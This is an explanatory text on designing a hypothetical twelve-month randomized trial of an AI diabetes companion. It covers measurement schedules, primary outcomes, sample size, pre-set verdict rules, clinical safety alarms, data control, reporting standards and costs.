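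Freezing the model for a year would keep updates from affecting the results, but it would deny participants improvements, and the team would still have to fix any dangerous flaw it discovered. Researchers can instead randomize when users get an update. If a new version arrives in month 6, a random half of users can get it then and the rest in month 8. Any difference in trust or strain between the halves during those two months comes from the update. Urgent safety fixes should go to everyone at once, and researchers should record the date.

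Control participants can also find their own companion. With about a third of American adults using chatbots for health, a control group in the United States would be unlikely to stay clear of AI for a year. Suppose a companion improves wellbeing by 0.20 standard deviations, and 90% of the companion group use it. If 30% of the control group use a chatbot that works equally well, the trial compares groups that differ by only 60 points in use:

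$$0.20 \times (0.90 - 0.30) = 0.12$$

The trial would understate both the effect and any harm by 40%. Researchers who know the two rates of use can divide 0.12 by the difference between them, 0.60, to recover 0.20, as in an encouragement design, provided that the other chatbots have the same effect. Sometimes the diluted figure is more useful, because a health service considering buying a companion wants to know what it adds to the chatbots patients already have.

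### When mood and use affect each other

Mood and use can affect each other over months. A man who feels low talks to his companion more, and the extra hours may make him feel better or worse, which changes how much he talks to it the next month.

The *random-intercept cross-lagged panel model*, which Ellen Hamaker and colleagues proposed in 2015, is the usual tool for separating the two directions. Like the equation that splits each person's use into an average and departures from it, the model compares people with their own usual levels, which are the random intercepts. It then asks whether someone who uses the companion more than usual in one month tends to be sadder than usual in the next:

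$$s_{i,t} = \alpha\, s_{i,t-1} + \beta\, u_{i,t-1} + \text{error}$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is how far person $i$'s sadness in month $t$ is above or below their usual level, and $u_{i,t-1}$ is the same for their use a month earlier. The coefficient $\alpha$ measures how long a bad spell lasts, and $\beta$ is the cross-lagged effect of use on later sadness. A matching equation estimates the effect of sadness on later use. Researchers need at least three waves to fit the model, so the Character.AI study, with two, could not have used it.

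Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.02 for each extra minute a day. In March, a woman is 1 point sadder than usual and uses her companion 20 minutes a day more than usual. The model predicts that in April she will be 0.3 × 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.7 points sadder than usual.

If the matching equation shows that each point of sadness adds 5 minutes of use a day the following month, sadness and use form a loop. One point of sadness in March leads to 5 extra minutes a day in April, which lead to 0.1 points of sadness in May. Both links could be statistically significant in a large study even though the loop is very weak.

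The model can show which change came first, which a single survey can't, but it can't show that one caused the other. If the woman's arthritis flares up in March, she may start asking her companion more questions right away and become worn down by the pain in April. The model would then show extra use preceding extra sadness even if the companion had no effect.

Weekly surveys may give a different $\beta$ from monthly ones, and monthly surveys will miss a change in mood that lasts only a few hours after a conversation. The model can also miss a steady effect, because if the companion has kept someone half a point sadder since before the first survey, the model treats that half point as part of the person's usual level. And $\beta$ is an average, so it could be zero for a companion that helps half its users and harms the other half equally.

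Changing use at random would give stronger evidence. Researchers could choose weeks at random, send participants reminders to use the companion in those weeks, and measure mood in the weeks that follow. Because the timing of the reminders would not depend on flare-ups or bad days, a difference in mood after those weeks would be an effect of the reminders, and probably of the extra use. Researchers would have to exclude anyone already struggling to cut down on using the companion.

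## A twelve-month study worked through

No participant will answer every useful question every week, so researchers who combine these designs have to leave some things out. The trial described here is hypothetical, and its results, prices and timings are invented.

Researchers randomly assign adults with type 2 diabetes to an AI health companion or to usual care, meaning the doctors, nurses and classes they already have. For nine months, the first group can talk to the companion about meals, blood sugar readings, exercise and worries, but it can't change medicine doses. The researchers then switch it off and measure both groups for three more months.

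The closest precedent is an Australian trial that recruited in 2016 and 2017. Gong, Baptista and colleagues (2020), in *My Diabetes Coach, a Mobile App–Based Interactive Conversational Agent*, gave 93 adults with type 2 diabetes an app in which an animated coach called Laura led them through scripted conversations. Another 94 adults received usual care. After twelve months, the change in long-term blood sugar differed between the groups by 0.04 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. Quality of life had improved slightly more in the app group. That group had the app for the whole year, so the trial couldn't show whether the gain would last after they stopped using it.

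The Australian control group received a quarterly newsletter and could use the app after the study. Both are cheap ways to keep a control group interested, and the example trial uses them too.

The study also accepts people with anxiety or suicidal thoughts, who may be the most vulnerable to strain. Nock, Kleiman and colleagues (2020) asked a panel of experts whether to exclude people at high risk of suicide from digital monitoring studies, and 19 of 21 said no (*Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*).

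### What to measure, and when

The table shows how many minutes each measurement takes, at about six questions a minute.

| Measured | Instrument | Start | Week 2 | Week 6 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes distress | Diabetes Distress Scale | 3 | – | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Wellbeing and anxiety | WHO-5 and GAD-7 | 2 | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
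| Emotional strain | Six draft questions, with causes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Trust | Guesses of accuracy by topic, and one concrete decision | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Reliance | Ten invented cases, half with wrong advice | – | – | – | 10 | – | 10 | – |
| Skills without the companion | Short test, such as spotting low blood sugar | 3 | – | – | – | 3 | – | 3 |
| Motivation | Treatment Self-Regulation Questionnaire | 3 | – | – | 3 | – | 3 | 3 |
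| Emotional dependence | A few questions about being without the companion | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clinicians and other chatbots | Short PEPPI, and questions about the latest visit | 2 | – | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mood in daily life | Momentary surveys, three a day for a week | 21 | – | – | 21 | – | 42 | – |
| Long-term blood sugar | Blood test | 15 | – | – | – | – | 15 | 15 |
| **Total minutes** | | **53** | **4** | **7** | **46** | **15** | **82** | **31** |

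Researchers also collect usage logs, phone step counts and medical records throughout the study, which takes participants no time once they have given permission. At every wave, clinicians score the companion's answers to a fixed set of questions so that the team can compare participants' trust with the companion's accuracy.

The team takes the first measurements before random assignment, so group assignment can't affect the answers. Trust probably changes fastest in the first weeks, and a frightening early experience could make someone quit before month 3, so the team asks about both in week 2. It measures again at week 6, when much of the novelty should have worn off. The month 3 results can be compared with those of the many trials that stop after eight or twelve weeks. Measuring at month 6 helps analysts see whether changes in use come before changes in mood.

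The companion is switched off at the end of month 9, and the measurements in month 12 show what remains without it. A long-term blood sugar test reflects roughly the previous two to three months, so the month 12 test mostly covers the time after the switch-off.

The momentary surveys run for four separate weeks: one before the start, one in month 3, the last week with the companion and the first week without it. The last two weeks matter most because by month 12 few people will remember how they felt on their third evening without the companion.

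### Four hours of someone's year

The total is 238 minutes, or about four hours. Control participants spend 15 minutes less because they skip the questions about trusting and needing the companion. They still complete the exercises that include wrong advice, so that both groups have the same practice.

Participants in the Australian trial chatted with Laura for an average of 243 minutes over the year, so those in the example trial could spend as long answering questions as using the companion. Four hours of questions about diabetes may lead people to manage it better. This shouldn't distort the comparison between groups much, since both answer nearly the same questions, but both could end up healthier than patients outside a study.

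*The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden* reports an experiment in which people who received more prompts a day found them more burdensome, by 0.83 standard deviations. They still answered a similar share of their prompts (68% against 71%), so a good response rate doesn't show that participants are comfortable. Research described in CREATE's *Investigating the effect of experience sampling study design* found that more frequent prompts led to more careless answers, but longer questionnaires did not. The example trial therefore sends three prompts a day with several questions each instead of six shorter ones.

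Momentary surveys can also upset people. Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, interviewed 16 people after a long study of suicidal thoughts. Some said the prompts had occasionally triggered or intensified those thoughts, although there was no evidence that the prompts had triggered suicidal actions. Some also found the prompts more burdensome over time. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* found no sign that repeated questions made such thoughts worse on average, but a few participants gave negative feedback. People in the example trial can therefore pause the prompts without leaving the study.

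### Choosing one main outcome

The main, or *primary*, outcome is the difference between the groups' scores on the Diabetes Distress Scale at month 9. Researchers choose a single primary outcome in advance because every extra one adds another chance of a false positive. The Australian trial had two, blood sugar and quality of life, and only quality of life improved significantly, with a p-value of 0.04. Researchers who test two primary outcomes often require a p-value below 0.025 for each, which this result would not have met.

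Diabetes distress is a suitable outcome for this trial because a companion could plausibly reduce it by answering questions at night, or increase it by nagging. Unlike trust in the companion, it can also be measured in the control group, which has no companion. Distress also has room to fall, as 32% of the Australian participants had severe diabetes distress at the start on a similar scale.

Long-term blood sugar is the strongest alternative. It matters for health, and people can't change it by answering more generously. *Evaluation of a Clinical Protocol–Guided Chatbot to Support Telecarers in Diabetes Management* cites a meta-analysis which found that chatbots lowered it by about 0.3 percentage points. But doctors adjust medicines when blood sugar rises, which can hide a companion's effect. A companion could also improve someone's readings while making them miserable. The trial measures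 blood sugar as a secondary outcome and is large enough to detect a fall of 0.3 percentage points.

The other alternative is to make emotional strain the primary outcome. It is closer to what the researchers want to know, but the six questions that measure it are an untested draft, and nobody knows how large a difference in score between groups would matter. This trial could supply the data to test the questions, and a later trial could use them for its primary outcome.

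The drawback of choosing distress is that participants know which group they are in, and those who like the companion may rate their distress too low. If distress fell but blood sugar, missed appointments and momentary mood did not improve, the result would be much less convincing.

### How many people

The trial aims to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, with an 80% chance of finding it if it exists. The number needed in each group at the end is

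$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.15^2} \approx 700$$

Here 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If 54% of participants leave, as in the exercise-partner trial, the number who must start is

$$\frac{700}{1 - 0.54} \approx 1{,}520$$

That makes about 1,520 people per group, or 3,040 in all.

An effect of 0.15 is small, but a true effect of 0.25 could shrink to that size if many control participants use their own chatbots.

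Starting with 1,520 people per group instead of 700 restores the precision lost to dropout but does not reduce bias. Suppose the most distressed companion users leave, which makes the companion look 0.10 standard deviations better than it is. With 700 people per group at the end, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.10 either side of the estimate. With 7,000 it extends about 0.03, but the estimate is still wrong by 0.10, so the larger trial would only give a narrower interval around a wrong estimate.

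Such losses are likely. Only 62% of the Australian participants gave complete data. People with missing blood results started with lower quality of life and more anxiety, and those with incomplete surveys were more likely to be in Laura's group. In the example trial, the team therefore sets aside money to phone a random sample of the people who leave. Keeping people in the study would also save money, because the team would need to recruit only about 1,130 people per group if 62% stayed to the end.

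### Deciding in advance what the results mean

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers publish how they will reach their verdict. It will depend on two results from month 9: average diabetes distress, and the share of people whose anxiety has reliably worsened, meaning their GAD-7 score has risen by at least 5 points.

| Verdict | Diabetes distress | Reliably worse anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Lower with the companion, and the confidence interval excludes zero | The interval rules out an increase of 5 percentage points or more |
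| Harm | Higher with the companion, and the interval excludes zero | Or more common with the companion, and the interval excludes zero |
| Undecided | Any other result | Any other result |

Suppose distress is 0.16 standard deviations lower in the companion group, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.26 lower. Anxiety has become reliably worse for 7% of the companion group and 6% of the control group. The interval for that difference is from about 2 percentage points lower to 4 points higher in the companion group, so the verdict is benefit.

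If the 7% were 10%, the interval would run from about 1 to 7 points more, and the verdict would be harm even though average distress had fallen. This rule prevents a developer from using a good average to hide the people who got worse. Some people will find it too strict, because most users would be better off. The published report would give both figures.

Results at month 12 can strengthen a verdict of benefit but can't reverse an unfavorable one. If the companion group is still less distressed than the control group, the benefit has lasted for at least three months. If it has become more distressed than the control group, losing the companion has probably done harm, which the researchers report separately. The verdict also changes from benefit to undecided if the benefit disappears once the researchers include what they learned from people who left.

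### Responding to alarms

Physicians watched patients chat with Google's AMIE and could stop a conversation for reasons set in advance, such as emotional distress. Brodeur and colleagues report that none had to. Watching live wouldn't work over nine months, because if 1,520 people each talked to the companion for as long as the Australians talked to Laura, physicians would have to watch more than 6,000 hours of conversation.

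In the example trial, a program checks every conversation as it happens. A study clinician who doesn't work for the company reads the conversations the program flags. Two researchers also read a random sample twice a week to find dangerous answers the program missed. Schäfer and colleagues had two team members review anonymised transcripts twice a week.

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes an AI coaching service that lets therapists read their own clients' conversations with the AI. The example trial doesn't give participants' doctors this access, because many people hide their AI use from doctors and might censor themselves if their doctors could read the conversations.

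| Alarm | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation suggests immediate danger | The companion pauses and shows crisis numbers, and a clinician calls | The pause is immediate, and the call comes as soon as possible and within 12 hours |
| A participant rates strain at 3 or 4 out of 4 and blames the companion | The team offers to turn off the feature responsible, and a clinician calls or texts | Two working days |
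| A GAD-7 score rises by 5 points or more | The participant answers again two weeks later, and a clinician calls if the score is still high | Two working days after the second score |

The deadline for responding to immediate danger follows Nock and colleagues, whose expert panel agreed on a response within 24 hours. A smaller majority supported a response within 12. The panel also agreed that researchers should check data at least every weekday and that a human should contact participants at high risk. It saw no reason to remove participants whose risk rises. In the example trial, participants who stop using the companion for safety reasons can still answer the surveys. Control participants with high strain or anxiety scores get a call too.

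*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) shows how much work alerts create. In this study of a mental health chatbot, 650 people set off 284 alerts in 30 days. Fifty came from conversations and the rest from a questionnaire item about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. At that rate, conversations in the example trial would produce about 117 alerts a month, or four a day. The trial's number would probably be lower, because Glasner and colleagues recruited people who already had symptoms of depression or anxiety.

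Clinicians in that study first tried to contact people an average of 11.5 minutes after an alert, but reached only 42% of those who had set one off. The example trial therefore asks everyone at the start to name a second contact person and to say whether they prefer calls or texts.

People may also hide distress to avoid a call. Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, questioned people after a month of momentary surveys in which high ratings of suicidal thoughts led to a call. Of the 81 who remembered having such thoughts during a survey, 59% had hidden or under-rated them at least once. Among those who had considered doing so, the most common reason was not wanting researchers to contact them.

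It isn't clear how much participants should know about the thresholds. Some of the experts Nock and colleagues consulted feared that explaining the monitoring in detail would make it less effective. Knorr and Ammerman recommend clear explanations, although many of their own participants hid their thoughts even after receiving a detailed one. The example trial tells people what leads to a call, because they can't give informed consent otherwise, and offers texts to make it easier to answer honestly.

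The protocol also has to define harm. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review, found that no study had defined adverse events for such chatbots and only two had formally monitored for them. In the example trial, adverse events include severe low blood sugar, emergency admissions, self-harm and any dose change someone makes on the companion's advice without asking a clinician. An independent board reviews these events every three months and can stop the trial.

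### Switching off, and who controls the data

Participants learn the switch-off date when they join and get reminders in months 7 and 8. Before the switch-off, they can download their conversations and a summary of their readings to take to their doctor. A nurse phones anyone whose answers to the dependence questions suggest they will struggle, and everyone has a number to call. Schäfer and colleagues let participants keep using the Clare chatbot for free after their study. Doing that in month 9 would ruin the example trial's withdrawal phase, so the trial offers the companion to both groups after month 12, unless it finds the companion harmful.

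Participants have the right to see and delete their conversations. The university holds the research data, and the company that makes the companion never receives them, as in the Clare study. But the company's servers handle the conversations, so the contract forbids the company from using them to train models or sell products.

If the company pays for the trial, it can comment on the protocol and the final paper. It can't choose the primary outcome, analyse the data, decide who counts as having dropped out, delay publication, overrule the safety board or update the model without telling the researchers.

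### Reporting it so that others can check

The team publishes its protocol before recruiting, following the *SPIRIT 2025 Statement*, and reports the results according to the *CONSORT 2025 statement*. These are the current general guidelines for trial protocols and reports. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020 as *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, adds 14 items to report, including the AI's version and an analysis of its errors.

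Few researchers follow it fully. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 reports of medical trials. Only 17 gave full details of the AI version, and none fully explained how the researchers had handled poor-quality input, such as vague questions.

CONSORT-AI also predates today's chatbots. Ko and colleagues point out that it doesn't require researchers to report the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers, or the settings that control how much those answers vary. In one simulation they cite, GPT-4o's leading diagnosis was right 100% of the time at the least random setting and 89.4% at a more random one. The example trial therefore reports the model version, system prompt, settings and means of access for every wave, with dates.

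*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) introduced CHART, a checklist for studies that test chatbots' health advice. It doesn't cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time, but Huo and colleagues suggest using it alongside the guidelines for those designs until they produce extensions. CHART fits the regular accuracy checks well because it requires researchers to report their questions, the chatbot's answers and any potentially harmful answers. It also requires them to state the funder's role.

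### What it costs, and what a smaller team could drop

Suppose participants receive $20 an hour, a blood test costs $25 and a clinician costs $120,000 a year. If everyone finished, payments would come to about $240,000 and blood tests to about $230,000. Keeping one clinician on call at all hours would take nearly five full-time staff and cost about $560,000 a year, more than the payments and blood tests combined. Two clinicians could check the data every weekday for $240,000, but people in danger at night would have only the automatic crisis messages until morning.

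A smaller team should first drop the momentary surveys at the start and in month 3, which saves each participant 42 minutes. It could then use blood tests that participants' doctors have already ordered, as the Australian team did when a result was less than three months old. It could also run the exercises with wrong advice in month 9 only, because the control group would still provide a comparison. The team should keep the control group, the strain questions, the calls to people who left and the month 12 measurements, because without them it couldn't judge whether the companion does harm or lasting good.

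The team can also recruit fewer people. If scores at the start and at month 9 correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the starting score reduces the 700 per group to about 450. With the same adjustment, a team that aims to detect only effects of 0.25 or larger needs about 350 people per group at the start to have about 160 at the end.

This adjustment does little for the safety comparison, so the full trial keeps 700 people. With 160 people per group, the interval for the share with worse anxiety extends about 5.5 percentage points either side of the estimate. A small team could therefore find a clear fall in distress and still have to call the result undecided, unless it pooled its data with other teams using the same questionnaires.
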